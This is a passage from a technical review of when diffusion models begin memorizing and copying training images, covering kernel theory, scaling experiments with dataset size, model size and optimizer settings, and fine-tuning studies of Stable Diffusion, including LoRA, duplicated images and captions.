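They tested the theory on small grayscale CelebA faces, using the kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network. They kept only the r modes with the largest eigenvalues and varied r instead of training time, since keeping fewer modes has roughly the same effect as stopping earlier. With 3,072 training images, a small r produced blurry faces. Larger values produced sharper new faces that differed from the corresponding training images in features such as hairstyle and accessories. When they kept every mode, all the examples they show reproduced training images. The r at which copying appeared grew in proportion to the number of training images, while the r needed for plausible faces barely changed. With the smallest training sets, copying appeared before the faces looked plausible.

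In this test, Urfin and colleagues started sampling from the same noise they had used in training, so their copy rates do not describe ordinary generation. The large group also contained about n eigenvalues rather than the d that the theory predicts. The researchers attribute this mismatch to the strong correlations in real photographs, which the theory's simple data lack.

Better evidence comes from a U-Net of ordinary width, whose kernel does change during training. Urfin and colleagues trained it on 256 faces and recomputed the kernel's eigenvalues as the network's output went from no copies to 86% copies. The two groups of eigenvalues remained distinct throughout. They then repeated the training with a penalty on large weights, set to suppress modes with eigenvalues below the n-th largest. The penalized network produced no copies in 10,000 steps, while about half of the unpenalized network's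 images were copies. The penalty did not worsen held-out loss. This suggests that the slow modes cause copying, although the experiment covers a single small network and training set.

### How well the assumptions hold

The scorelet calculation gives a lower bound on the learning time of the slowest mode in the scorelet. Some of the other modes could be faster, but the Rayleigh quotient is an average of eigenvalues that are never negative, so modes with eigenvalues over ten times that average can make up at most a tenth of the scorelet, measured by squared size. The calculation gives no upper bound, so memorization could take far longer.

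To test how tight the bound is, Favero and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 8,192 ReLU units on points from a 64-dimensional Gaussian distribution, at one noise level at a time. They used the loss gap to identify when memorization began. With 128 training points, onset time grew as 1/σ, and at a fixed noise level it grew in proportion to n. Both results match the predicted n/σ^ν with ν = 1, so the bound is off by at most a constant factor here.

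Favero and colleagues also tested the assumption of a fixed kernel by repeating the experiment with a different scale for the initial weights, which lets the network's internal features, and hence its kernel, change substantially during training. The results were still consistent with both relationships. Replacing plain gradient descent with Adam, the optimizer that most diffusion models use, changed the onset time by a constant factor, but it remained proportional to n. Although these networks are far simpler than an image generator, onset times measured in larger models also grow roughly in proportion to n.

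The assumption that training images are far apart fails when a set contains duplicates. An image that appears k times has weight k/n in the loss, so a model should learn the pull toward it about k times sooner. This agrees with the finding that the images copied by released versions of Stable Diffusion are mostly ones that were repeated in their training data.

The proofs also assume that the model's output starts at zero, so the model must learn both the shared and the image-specific structure. A pretrained model already has much of the shared structure. In a kernel model, the starting point changes how much of each mode is left to learn but not the speed of learning, which suggests that fitting the image-specific part would still take time proportional to n. But pretraining also changes the kernel, which could make the image-specific modes faster or slower to learn.

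A more serious problem is that fitting the remainder near the training images may not be enough to copy them. In the idealized network of Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues, with n proportional to d, overfitting begins after a time of order n, as in the other results, but copying takes longer than any fixed power of d. In that model, only the start of overfitting grows linearly with n. The random-feature calculation of Bonnaire and colleagues likewise concerns losses and errors in the score and does not count copies.

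Real U-Nets behave differently. Bonnaire and colleagues found that copying in their CelebA models began some time after the loss gap opened, but both times grew in proportion to n. The theory therefore explains well why overfitting is slow, but explains less well why real networks copy so soon afterward. Architecture may be part of the reason. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues name convolution and attention as features that could free a network from the limits of their model, and the convolutional kernel that Urfin and colleagues tested reproduced training images.

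These calculations also leave out the prompt. *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features* (Kim and Lee, 2026) analyzes a random-feature model that receives a condition, such as a caption, that belongs to a single training image. It finds that a model with fewer features can memorize when the condition is more informative.

U-Nets trained to produce 32 by 32 pixel faces from smaller versions showed a similar effect. A network given an 8 by 8 pixel version of a training face copied that face, while the output of a network given 2 by 2 pixel versions stayed varied. Given 8 by 8 versions of new faces, the first network produced new images, but those for the same condition were nearly identical. A search for copies that used only new conditions would have missed the memorization.

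Kim and Lee study the end of training, so their result gives no onset time. Each image and its caption still have a weight of 1/n in the loss, which is a reason to expect onset time to grow linearly with n in text-to-image models too. The extra delay from the factor σ^ν may not apply to these models. With a unique caption, the empirical score points toward one training image even at high noise, where σ^ν is no longer small. The model could learn this by distinguishing captions instead of nearly identical noisy images. Detailed, distinctive captions might therefore make memorization start earlier.

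## How onset depends on dataset size, model size and optimizer settings

If the time needed to fit the image-specific part of the score is proportional to the training set size n, doubling the training set should double the number of steps before onset. Several groups have tested this by training diffusion models from scratch on sets of different sizes and following each run until the model produced copies. They agree about the effect of dataset size and largely about that of model size, but disagree about batch size, and therefore about whether memorization depends on how often a model sees each image. None of the experiments in this section started from a pretrained model, so applying their results to fine-tuning is an extrapolation.

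### Dataset size

Favero and colleagues used the largest network, a U-Net with about half a billion weights. They trained it on 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 CIFAR-10 images for 262,144 steps, using the Adam optimizer and batches of 128, with three runs per dataset size. At regular checkpoints they measured the validation loss, generated 32,768 pictures and counted copies. They defined onset as the first step at which the loss gap exceeded a fixed threshold. They fitted a power law, τ_mem ∝ n^β, and found β close to 1 for each threshold they tried. When fitted only to runs with at most 2,048 images, the law predicted onset for 16,384 images to within 12% of the measured value. A text-diffusion model with 165 million weights, trained on 64 to 1,024 Wikipedia passages, also gave an exponent close to 1.

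Bonnaire and colleagues covered a wider range of dataset sizes with a much smaller U-Net of 4 million weights. They trained it on 128 to 32,768 CelebA portraits, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels and converted to grayscale. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which adds a fraction of earlier updates to each new one. Each batch held 512 images, or the whole training set if it was smaller.

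One study located onset by counting copies among 10,000 generated images. FID reached its best value after about 100,000 steps, regardless of training set size. Copying began at about 300 steps per training image, or roughly 300,000 steps for 1,024 portraits. The model trained on that set produced no copies at 190,000 steps, but 47% of its images were copies at 1.62 million steps. With 32,768 portraits, the training and held-out losses were still close after 11 million steps.

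Marion and Wu trained U-Nets of 3 to 201 million weights on CIFAR-10 with Adam. They varied one setting at a time: the training set size n from 2,048 to 16,384, the number of weights, the batch size from 16 to 128, and the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.0004. They defined onset as the step at which the held-out loss begins to diverge from the training loss. Rather than fit an exponent, they divided the number of steps in each run by its n. The curves for different training set sizes then coincided up to onset, as expected if the onset step is proportional to n.

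With photographs, it is hard to tell whether the difficulty of the subject also affects onset. Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, controlled difficulty by training diffusion transformers on artificial images. Each image was a 6 by 6 grid of black and white cells, divided into groups that each had to contain an even number of black cells. This rule is harder to learn for larger groups, and the model needed about 1,000 steps for groups of two cells, 10,000 for groups of three and 100,000 for groups of four.

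Wang and colleagues defined onset as the first step at which more than 10% of the generated grids exactly matched a training grid. Onset hardly changed with the rule. Across all rules, it grew as n^1.14, where n is the number of training grids, with exponents between 1.05 and 1.25 for individual rules. A model can therefore memorize training grids before it learns a hard rule. With groups of six cells, this happened with 1,024 or 2,048 training grids, but with 4,096 or more the model learned the rule first.

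The difference between an exponent of 1 and one of 1.14 matters mainly for long extrapolations. Going from 1,000 to 64,000 images delays onset by a factor of 64 if the exponent is 1 (exact proportionality), and by about 115 if it is 1.14. Assuming proportionality would therefore lead someone to expect copying too early, which is the safer mistake. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports the opposite deviation for networks that learn labels, which need fewer passes to memorize a larger set, down to a limiting value.

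The proportionality holds in all these setups, but the constant varies widely. In the CelebA runs, 300 steps per image at a batch size of 512 is about 150,000 passes through the data. Wang and colleagues put onset at around 10,000 passes. When the half-billion-weight network finished training on its largest dataset, after 2,048 passes, 1% of its outputs were already copies. These models differ in size, data, optimizer and definition of onset, so the number of steps or passes measured on one is a poor guide to onset in another.

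### Model size

Larger networks begin to copy sooner. Bonnaire and colleagues varied the width of their U-Net (the number of feature channels in its layers) from 16 to 32 to 64, which gave networks with 1, 4 and 16 million weights. The time needed to produce good samples was inversely proportional to the width, and the onset time was proportional to n, the number of training images, divided by the width. Since the number of weights grows with the square of the width, a network with four times as many weights took half as many steps both to produce good samples and to start copying, so the ratio between the two times did not change.

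Marion and Wu also found that larger networks begin memorizing earlier and produce better samples before they do. A larger training set also improves the samples but delays memorization. They conclude that the ratio of model capacity to dataset size cannot explain both onset and sample quality, because enlarging the model and shrinking the dataset both raise that ratio but have opposite effects on quality.

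Wang and colleagues' transformers behaved similarly. The smallest, with 2.2 million weights, copied almost nothing in a million steps. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) reports that, up to a certain capacity, larger models trained on strings from an artificial grammar had a shorter period of generating new, valid strings before they began to copy. Onset also varied within the training set, as the models reproduced typical strings earlier than unusual ones even though every string occurred only once.

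### Capacity or training time

The older explanation for why diffusion models produce new images is that they are too small to memorize. Yoon and colleagues put this most directly, proposing that a model generalizes when it fails to memorize, which happens when the training set is large and the network is comparatively narrow. Kadkhodaie and colleagues compared trained networks and found that copying disappeared as the training set grew, which fits this view.

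Gu and colleagues measured the largest training set for which at least 90% of a network's outputs were still copies of training images at the end of training. For their standard U-Net on CIFAR-10, this was about 1,000 images. Making the network two and a half times as wide raised it to about 5,000.

Making the network deeper had a less regular effect. The number of images the network could memorize rose as the blocks at each resolution increased from two to six, then fell. A network with twelve blocks and 138 million weights could memorize only between 1,000 and 2,000 images. The network's design also mattered. When two standard U-Nets were trained on the same 1,000 images, over 90% of one's outputs were copies, compared with about 45% of the other's. The number of weights is therefore a poor measure of how much a network can memorize.

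Resolution also had a large effect. The same network could memorize slightly more than 4,000 CIFAR-10 images when they were reduced from 32 by 32 pixels to 16 by 16, and about 8,000 at 8 by 8. Using images from more classes, or more varied images within a class, lowered the number it could memorize only a little.

As with the pairs of CelebA networks, though, the half-billion-weight network generated new images and later copied without changing size, so capacity cannot be the whole explanation. Gu and colleagues also found evidence of this. Their network never produced a copy when they trained it on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, and they first suspected that it lacked the capacity. But when they gave each image its own label, more than 65% of the outputs were copies after 12,000 passes. The label input adds some weights, but the larger effect probably comes from the labels identifying the images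 for the network, as unique captions do. The size a network needs to memorize a training set thus depends on the input it receives.

A larger training set delays copying and also slows or limits it once it has begun. Gu and colleagues gave every training set the same number of passes in batches of the same size, so the number of steps grew in proportion to the number of images, n. After 40,000 passes, the copy rate was above 90% for 1,000 images, about 61% for 2,000 and only around 10% for 5,000, so the number of steps per image does not fully explain how much a model copies. Marion and Wu also found that copying increased more slowly after onset in larger training sets, even after they had rescaled the steps by n.

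Bonnaire and colleagues combine both explanations in one diagram whose axes are the number of training images and the number of weights. As in their random-feature model, a network with p weights cannot memorize a training set larger than some threshold n*(p). Whether it memorizes a smaller set depends on when training stops.

The diagram's second boundary depends on training time. At any given step, a model has begun to copy only if its training set is below a certain size, and that size grows as training continues. Bonnaire and colleagues measured this boundary at τ_gen, the step at which samples first reach good quality, and at three and eight times τ_gen. They expect it to approach n*(p) with unlimited training, but they did not train long enough to locate that threshold.

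According to the fitted relationships, the network of width 32 produces good samples after roughly 100,000 steps and starts copying after roughly 300n steps, where n is the number of training portraits. The two times are equal when n is a little over 300. With fewer portraits, copying starts before the samples are good, so no checkpoint produces samples that are both good and original. By 800,000 steps, copying should have started for datasets of up to about 2,500 portraits. Both times are inversely proportional to width, so the dataset size at which they are equal is nearly the same for all three networks. Network size should matter more for the final threshold.

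A large pretrained network very likely has the capacity to memorize the small datasets used in fine-tuning, so when training stops should matter more than the network's size.

### Learning rate, optimizer and weight decay

The learning rate sets the size of each weight update. In the kernel models of the previous section, progress depends on the number of steps times the learning rate, so doubling the rate should halve the number of steps before onset. In Marion and Wu's experiments, higher rates led to earlier onset, but by less than this predicts. They attribute this to a known limit of gradient descent, which is that beyond a certain rate, learning no longer speeds up in proportion to the size of the updates. Their highest rate was close to the point at which training fails.

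Higher learning rates also gave better samples before onset. *Taking a Big Step* suggests this may be because the minimum that corresponds to the empirical score is usually sharp, meaning that the loss rises steeply on all sides, and gradient descent with a high learning rate cannot settle in such a minimum. But that argument applies to the end of training, and Marion and Wu saw the improvement long before then. They regard the effect of the learning rate during training as an open problem.

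The optimizer seems to affect how many steps onset takes but not how onset depends on dataset size n. Bonnaire and colleagues compared SGD with Adam on data from a mixture of two Gaussians in eight dimensions. Onset was proportional to n with both, though Adam needed far fewer steps. Favero and colleagues ran a similar comparison on strings from an artificial grammar, setting each optimizer to the highest learning rate at which training was stable. Copying then began after about the same number of steps with both. Differences between optimizers may therefore partly reflect their learning rates.

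Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, can suppress copying almost completely. Gu and colleagues trained on 1,000 and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with different amounts of it:

| Weight decay | Copy rate, n = 1,000 | Copy rate, n = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 61% |
| 0.001 | 92% | 58% |
| 0.01 | 89% | 36% |
| 0.05 | 14% | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 1.3% | 0% |

Small amounts of weight decay made almost no difference. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) also reports less copying with weight decay, in networks trained on mixtures of Gaussians. The table gives copy rates only at the end of training, so it does not show whether copying began later or reached a lower final level. Another common practice, sampling from a running average of the weights instead of their latest values, left the copy rate at 90% to 92% for 1,000 images.

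### Does repetition cause memorization?

Duplicates within a training set speed up memorization, as the previous section explained, but whether repeated passes through a set without duplicates do the same is a separate question. Experiments on dataset size cannot answer it when the batch size is fixed, because steps and passes increase together. Wang and colleagues, for example, attribute onset to the number of updates per training example, but their scaling runs all used batches of 256, so the number of passes could also explain their results.

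Changing the batch size can show whether onset depends on the number of training steps or the number of passes through the dataset. Suppose a model trained on 2,000 images in batches of 16 begins to copy them after 10,000 steps, or 80 passes. With batches of 64, copying would still begin after 10,000 steps (320 passes) if steps determine onset, but after 2,500 steps (80 passes) if passes do.

The experiments that vary the batch size do not agree:

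| Study | Model and data | Optimizer | Batch size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favero and colleagues | One hidden layer, 128 random points | SGD | 8 to 128 | Same number of steps |
| Bonnaire and colleagues | U-Net, 128 to 512 faces | SGD with momentum | Whole training set | Steps proportional to n |
| Bonnaire and colleagues | Small residual network, 256 to 4,096 points | SGD with momentum, Adam | Whole training set | Steps proportional to n |
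| Marion and Wu | U-Net, CIFAR-10 | Adam | 16 to 128 | Steps inversely proportional to batch size |

In the full-batch runs, copying began later with 512 faces than with 128. Each step in these runs is one pass through the data, so copying would have begun at the same step for both if the number of repetitions alone determined onset. Bonnaire and colleagues therefore conclude that repetition is not the cause. Favero and colleagues call the belief that repetition causes copying a common misconception.

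Marion and Wu found the opposite in a more realistic model. With eight times as many images per batch, onset came after about one eighth as many steps, so it always came after roughly the same number of passes through the dataset. Batch size did not affect how fast copying increased afterward, though smaller batches gave better samples before onset. Combined with their result for dataset size, this means the number of steps before onset is proportional to n divided by the batch size. If that held for every batch size, onset in full-batch training would not depend on n, which contradicts the full-batch results.

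Gu and colleagues also varied the batch size from 128 to 896 and found that the copy rate barely changed, staying between 90% and 93% for 1,000 images and between 57% and 63% for 2,000. This result is predicted both by the view that the number of passes matters and by the kernel models, in which the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate matters. The experiment held both quantities fixed, because the number of passes stayed the same and the learning rate rose in proportion to the batch size while the number of steps fell by a factor of seven.

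The most obvious difference between the conflicting experiments is the optimizer. With plain SGD, an image's average influence per step does not depend on the batch size, but Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of its gradient's size. In small batches, random variation can make up most of that size, and this variation falls with the square root of the batch size. Larger batches can therefore reduce the divisor and enlarge the consistent part of each update, so a model trained with Adam could memorize in fewer steps.

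A rough calculation suggests that this is not enough. Going from batches of 16 to batches of 128 would reduce the number of steps by at most a factor of √8, or about 2.8, whereas inverse proportionality requires a factor of 8. Bonnaire and colleagues also used Adam in some of their full-batch runs on artificial data and still found onset proportional to n. Those batches held at least 256 points of only eight numbers each, so random variation may have been too small for the effect to appear.

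Onset may depend on the number of passes over the data when batches are small and on the number of training steps when they are large. Marion and Wu tested batch sizes only up to 128, the smallest used in the full-batch experiments on faces. The single-layer networks of Favero and colleagues showed no such change between batch sizes of 8 and 128, but they were trained with SGD on simple random data, one noise level at a time. The opposing evidence is also limited, because it covers an eightfold range of batch sizes and relies on curves that coincide after rescaling, without a fitted exponent.

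A direct test would be to train the same U-Net on the same images with batch sizes from 16 up to the whole training set, once with SGD and once with Adam, using a fixed learning rate for each optimizer. If onset in steps depended on batch size only under Adam, the optimizer would explain the conflict. If it depended on batch size under SGD too, the result from single-layer networks would not apply to image models. Repeating the runs with a second value of n would show whether the dependence on n disappears when the batch grows with the training set. Measuring when onset occurs by both the loss gap and the number of copies would also help, because existing studies mix the two.

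Fine-tuning usually combines Adam with small batches, so Marion and Wu's setup resembles it most closely. Increasing the batch size during fine-tuning may therefore cause copying to begin after fewer steps.

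## What happens when Stable Diffusion is fine-tuned

Fine-tuning seems to follow the same course as training from scratch. The loss on new images falls, then the loss gap opens, and copying begins if training continues. The most direct evidence comes from Favero and colleagues, who fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v2.1 far beyond the point where the gap opened. However, their experiment shows only roughly when copying began. In most other fine-tuning studies, researchers examined models after training had ended, so these studies are better evidence of what increases or reduces copying than of when it begins.

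### A long run on 8,192 images

Favero and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion's U-Net on 8,192 images at 256 by 256 pixels, with one caption per image, and left the text encoder and autoencoder unchanged. The images came from LAION-10k, a random sample of 10,000 captioned images from LAION-2B, the web collection that Stable Diffusion's developers used for pretraining. They used batches of 16, raised the learning rate to 0.000005 over the first 5,000 steps, and then held it there. Training ran for 262,144 steps, or 512 passes through the training images. They tracked the loss on the training images and on 1,024 held-out image-caption pairs.

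Both losses fell at first and later diverged, which the researchers take as the onset of memorization. To check for copying, they generated 200 pictures at step 8,192 (16 passes), their early-stopping point, and another 200 at the end. They scored each picture by its SSCD similarity to the closest training image. The baseline was the average similarity between real LAION-10k pictures and their nearest neighbors in the collection. At step 8,192, the generated pictures were about as varied as the real ones. By the end, their similarity to the training set had doubled, and some were clear copies with scores above 0.5.

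Stopping at step 8,192 would therefore have prevented most of the copying, but the result does not show when copying began. The final checkpoint came after 32 times as many steps as the early one, and Favero and colleagues do not report scores for the steps in between or a copy rate. A sample of 200 pictures could also miss rare copies at the early checkpoint. Copying lagged behind the loss gap in the CelebA models that Bonnaire and colleagues trained from scratch, but it is unclear how large the lag was in the fine-tuned model.

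In *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the same base model on LAION-10k with the same image size, batch size and learning rate, but stopped after 100,000 steps, or 160 passes. They then generated 4,000 pictures from the training captions. The top 5% had an SSCD similarity above 0.638, so at least one picture in twenty exceeded the usual cutoff of 0.5. If the two experiments are comparable, copying became common somewhere between 16 and 160 passes. They may not be comparable, because Favero and colleagues, who built on this study's code, do not say which prompts they used, and training captions bring out more copying than new prompts would.

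Favero and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on subsets of other sizes and report that onset, measured by the loss gap, was proportional to subset size, n. None of these subsets can have held more than 10,000 images, the size of LAION-10k. Favero and colleagues fitted an exponent only for models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 images and Wikipedia text, so the evidence for proportionality in fine-tuning is a comparison of loss curves from one base model. Favero's doctoral thesis, *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), describes the same run, so it is not an independent test.

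Somepalli and colleagues provide some indirect support. Their generated images became more similar to the training set with longer training. When they fine-tuned for a fixed number of steps on larger portions of a 100,000-image sample, similarity generally fell. Both trends are consistent with memorization starting later for larger training sets, but neither establishes how much later.

### Images the base model may have seen before

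Because LAION-10k is a sample of LAION-2B, Stable Diffusion may already have trained on many of the same pictures, including those in the validation set. The overlap is probably incomplete, since the developers removed duplicates from version 2.1's pretraining data.

The model learned to copy these images mostly during fine-tuning, not pretraining. When Somepalli and colleagues generated images with the base model before fine-tuning, the similarity scores were much lower.

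The overlap could still affect the loss gap. It should not create a gap at the start, assuming both sets are random draws from the same collection, because pretraining would have lowered the loss on both equally. Later, it could make the measured onset too late or too early. If the model retains something about the validation images, its loss on them is lower than on truly new images, which narrows the gap and delays the measured onset. But if fine-tuning erases what the model retained, the validation loss rises for a reason unrelated to copying the training set, and the gap opens too early.

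Both effects are probably small, because a picture that appears once among two billion contributes very little to the pretraining loss, but nobody appears to have measured them. A validation set of photographs taken after the base model's release would avoid the problem.

Using LAION images also made this an unusual case of fine-tuning, because the base model already modeled this kind of picture well. Some of the early fall in validation loss may reflect adjustment to 256 by 256 pixels, which is smaller than the model's usual output. A model fine-tuned on X-rays or one illustrator's drawings has much more to learn. Useful learning would then take longer, while learning details of individual images might take about as long as before, leaving less time between the two. Step 8,192 is therefore not a safe stopping point for other collections, even ones of the same size.

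### What a pretrained start changes

In a kernel model, as noted earlier, pretraining changes how much of each mode is left to learn but not the speed of learning. For a pretrained network, the error that remains in mode m at training time τ is

eₘ(τ) = exp(−λₘτ)(hₘ − aₘ)

where λₘ is the mode's eigenvalue, hₘ is the amount of the mode in the empirical score, and aₘ is the amount that the pretrained network has already learned. Favero and colleagues solve the equation only for a network that starts from zero, so this is a deduction from their theory and not one of their results.

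Suppose the shared part of the score has eigenvalue 1, the image-specific part has eigenvalue 1/8,000, and pretraining has already removed 90% of the shared error. The shared error then falls to 1% of its original size at τ = 2.3, compared with τ = 4.6 without pretraining. The model learns a tenth of the image-specific part by about τ = 843 with or without pretraining. On this account, pretraining makes good samples appear sooner, but not copies.

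The weak point is that pretraining can also change the eigenvalues, and one comparison suggests that it made the image-specific modes faster to learn. Favero and colleagues trained a half-billion-weight U-Net from scratch on 8,192 CIFAR-10 images for as many steps as Stable Diffusion was fine-tuned, and both models copied by the end. But Stable Diffusion's learning rate was a twentieth as high, so it apparently needed less training, measured as steps times learning rate, to learn individual images. Pretraining may be the reason, but Stable Diffusion also received a caption with each image, which makes the image easier to single out, and the two networks differ in size and design.

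The equation also assumes that fine-tuning changes the model's output roughly in proportion to the change in its weights. This may be more accurate for fine-tuning than for training from scratch, because fine-tuning makes small updates, but it does not hold in general. Favero studies task arithmetic, which adds the weight changes from separate fine-tuning runs to combine their effects, and finds that linear fine-tuning does not account for it.

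### From the gist of an image to an exact copy

Training with a single image shows more directly what pretraining contributes. With only one image, there is no shared structure to learn across training images, so any general knowledge in the output must come largely from the base model. Saglietti, Giammanco and colleagues (2026) did this with Stable Diffusion v2.1 in *From Gist to Verbatim*. They froze the model's weights and trained only eight vectors of 1,024 numbers each, which influence the U-Net in the same way as a caption. They repeated this for each of 30 pictures of animals, vehicles and faces that Stable Diffusion itself had generated.

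At successive checkpoints, they generated pictures from different starting noise and measured how far the average picture was from the target. They measured this distance both with DINOv2, a network whose features describe what an image depicts, and in the autoencoder's compressed representation, which is sensitive to exact appearance. The DINOv2 distance dropped sharply within about 100 steps. At the median, the autoencoder distance took 21 times as long as the DINOv2 distance to fall halfway. Between these two drops, the model generated the same person with varying poses, clothes and lighting. By step 2,500, it produced the training image regardless of the starting noise.

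The vectors also generalized during the intermediate stage. Saglietti and colleagues tested this with 30 faces, using every person's vectors to calculate the denoising loss on new pictures of each person. During this stage, the right person's vectors gave the lowest loss about 80% of the time. Accuracy then fell toward chance, or one in thirty, as each person's vectors came to encode one exact picture.

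LoRA fine-tuning on a single image and training the vectors on outside photographs both produced a similar sequence. But for images very different from the base model's training data, the intermediate stage shrank or disappeared. This could also happen when people fine-tune on specialized material such as medical scans, for which the base model has little relevant general knowledge.

Saglietti and colleagues explain the order with a simplified model in which an image has many yes-or-no features, such as "contains a face" or "has an arm in this exact position". If r is the list of differences between the target's features and those the model currently produces on average, training changes it as

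dr/dτ = −ηΣr

where η is the learning rate and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features in the model's own output. A feature that appears in a share p of the outputs has variance p(1 − p). For a feature present in 30% of outputs, the variance is 0.21, while for one present in 0.1% it is about 0.001. If the features are independent, the model therefore responds to the common one about 200 times as fast at first. Here the learning rates depend on what the base model already generates, contrary to the simple deduction above. Saglietti and colleagues offer this as an interpretation and do not claim to have shown that Stable Diffusion works this way.

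These experiments make it plausible that a pretrained model learns a picture's content well before it can reproduce the picture exactly. They do not establish an onset time for ordinary fine-tuning, because most of them trained a handful of vectors instead of the network's weights, and none measured a loss gap.

### Duplicated images and distinctive captions

Duplicates explain much of the copying by released versions of Stable Diffusion, so removing them before fine-tuning seems an obvious remedy. Somepalli and colleagues tested how much duplication matters by making some LAION-10k images five times as likely to appear in training. In one version a repeated image always had the same caption, and in another its caption varied. They also tried giving every image 20 extra captions, written by the captioning model BLIP. The table gives the SSCD similarity that the top 5% of generated pictures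 exceeded:

| Training set | Original captions | With extra captions for every image |
|---|---|---|
| No duplicates | 0.638 | 0.420 |
| Duplicates with the same caption | 0.663 | 0.470 |
| Duplicates with varied captions | 0.576 | 0.470 |

Duplicating images together with their captions raised the similarity score only slightly, while varying the captions lowered it much more. A model trained on each image equally often still copies, so removing duplicates is not enough to prevent copying. On LAION-10k, similarity rose until the duplicated images were ten times as likely to appear, and then fell.

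A caption used for only one image identifies that image at any noise level, but the model cannot use it this way if the caption changes from one pass to the next. Somepalli and colleagues compare distinctive captions to keys that retrieve particular images from the model's memory.

Further experiments used Imagenette, a collection of photographs from ten object classes. Copying was lowest when every photograph had the caption "An image" and highest when each had its own BLIP description. Random six-token strings, which also identify each photograph, led to less copying than the descriptions. A caption therefore seems to aid memorization most when it is both distinctive and related to the picture. Training the text encoder as well as the U-Net increased copying with every type of caption.

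*Mitigate Replication and Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that more general captions reduced copying in Stable Diffusion v2.1 fine-tuned on 10,000 random LAION images. The study settled on five-word captions. However, a model trained on vague captions has less opportunity to learn what detailed prompts mean.

Fine-tuned models copy some training images more readily than others, even when those images are not duplicated. In the LAION-10k experiments, generated images with high similarity scores tended to match visually simple training images, with a correlation of about −0.3 between similarity and complexity. A plain logo may therefore appear in the output well before a crowded street scene. But part of this correlation may come from SSCD, the similarity measure, which sometimes gives high scores to images that share only a simple texture.

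### How many weights to train

Fine-tuning only a small part of the network usually reduces copying. In *MemControl*, Dutt, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on about 110,000 chest X-rays and their written reports. They compared full fine-tuning of the U-Net with training only its attention layers and with two methods that train far fewer parameters. SV-DIFF changes only the singular values of weight matrices, and DiffFit mainly trains bias terms and added scaling factors. They also searched automatically for the set of trainable parameters that best combined image quality with low copying.

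To count copies, they generated many pictures for each prompt and looked for groups of nearly identical ones. They calculated FID for the X-rays with a network trained on chest X-rays. They then repeated the comparison on Imagenette, using the parameters that the search had selected for X-rays:

| What they trained | Copies, X-rays | FID, X-rays | Copies, Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 0 | 323.8 | 105 |
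| Whole U-Net | 356 | 35.8 | 226 |
| Attention layers | 358 | 40.3 | 194 |
| DiffFit | 69 | 15.2 | 144 |
| SV-DIFF | 63 | 12.8 | 172 |
| Searched subset | 28 | 11.9 | 108 |

Training the searched subset, only 0.019% of the U-Net's parameters, produced the best X-rays, so copying did not fall merely because the model had learned less about X-rays. But training just the attention layers led to as much copying of X-rays as training the whole U-Net, so the number of trained weights is not the only factor.

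In the Imagenette column, the attack counted 105 copies from the base model before any fine-tuning, so many of the "copies" must be false alarms or images that the model learned in pretraining. Full fine-tuning added 121 to that baseline, and the searched subset added 3.

These counts all come from the end of training, so the smaller methods may only delay onset. In that case, their advantage would shrink with longer training.

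Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models*, describe LoRA memorization as relatively weak under standard conditions, citing Gu and colleagues. To produce strong memorization for their experiments, they repeated each of 50 images 50 times in the training set. With a dataset of about 800 Pokémon pictures, the repeated images then made up roughly three quarters of all training examples. Each had about as much weight in the loss as an image in a set of 65, so strong copying is not surprising.

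Their own measurements make "weak" look somewhat optimistic. The table shows the average SSCD similarity between generated pictures and the corresponding training images, before and after they removed the duplicates and retrained:

| Training images | Model | With duplicates | Without duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Pokémon | SDXL | 0.74 | 0.63 |
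| Celebrity portraits | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Celebrity portraits | SDXL | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Art from LAION | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Art from LAION | SDXL | 0.79 | 0.73 |

SDXL is a larger successor to the early versions of Stable Diffusion. Even without duplicates, every average similarity score is above the usual cutoff of 0.5. Some of that similarity probably comes from the collections themselves, because Pokémon drawings resemble one another, as do close-up portraits. Without a comparable score for the base model, we can't tell how much of the similarity is due to memorization. The evidence supports the view that repetition makes LoRA copying much worse, but it does not show that a LoRA trained without repeats avoids copying.

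Yu and colleagues also linked copying to specific components of the LoRA weights. A LoRA correction of rank r is a sum of r components, each mapping one input direction to one output direction. They scored each component by how well its two directions lined up with the main directions of the pretrained weight matrix. When they kept only the well-aligned components, similarity to the repeated images fell to the base model's level, while aesthetic scores held up. When they kept only the poorly aligned ones, the model still copied and its pictures looked worse.

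General adaptation thus seems to reuse directions already in the pretrained network, while copying relies more on new ones. That would help explain why general adaptation comes first in fine-tuning. However, the analysis covers only LoRAs that had finished training on heavily repeated images, so it does not show the order in which the components formed.

### A few images, and newer models

People often fine-tune on far fewer images than LAION-10k contains, sometimes only one. With so few images, a model can copy details of a training image before it has learned the subject, which reverses the expected order. *T-LoRA* (2025) presents a variant of LoRA for learning a subject from a single photograph and compares it with ordinary LoRA at successive training steps. After 200 steps, an ordinary LoRA of rank 64 generated a cat together with a flower from the training photograph, although it had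 not yet learned what the cat looked like. With a toy duck, some pictures at that step lacked the background described in the prompt, while others did not show the right duck. The variant needed slightly more steps to learn the subject but copied less of the pose and background.

This seems to conflict with the single-image experiments of Saglietti and colleagues, in which the model produced the general content well before the exact picture, but the two studies measure different things. A generated picture can be far from an exact copy and still contain a flower specific to the training photograph. A search for copies of whole images would miss this, but it is already a failure for someone who wants the cat in a new setting.

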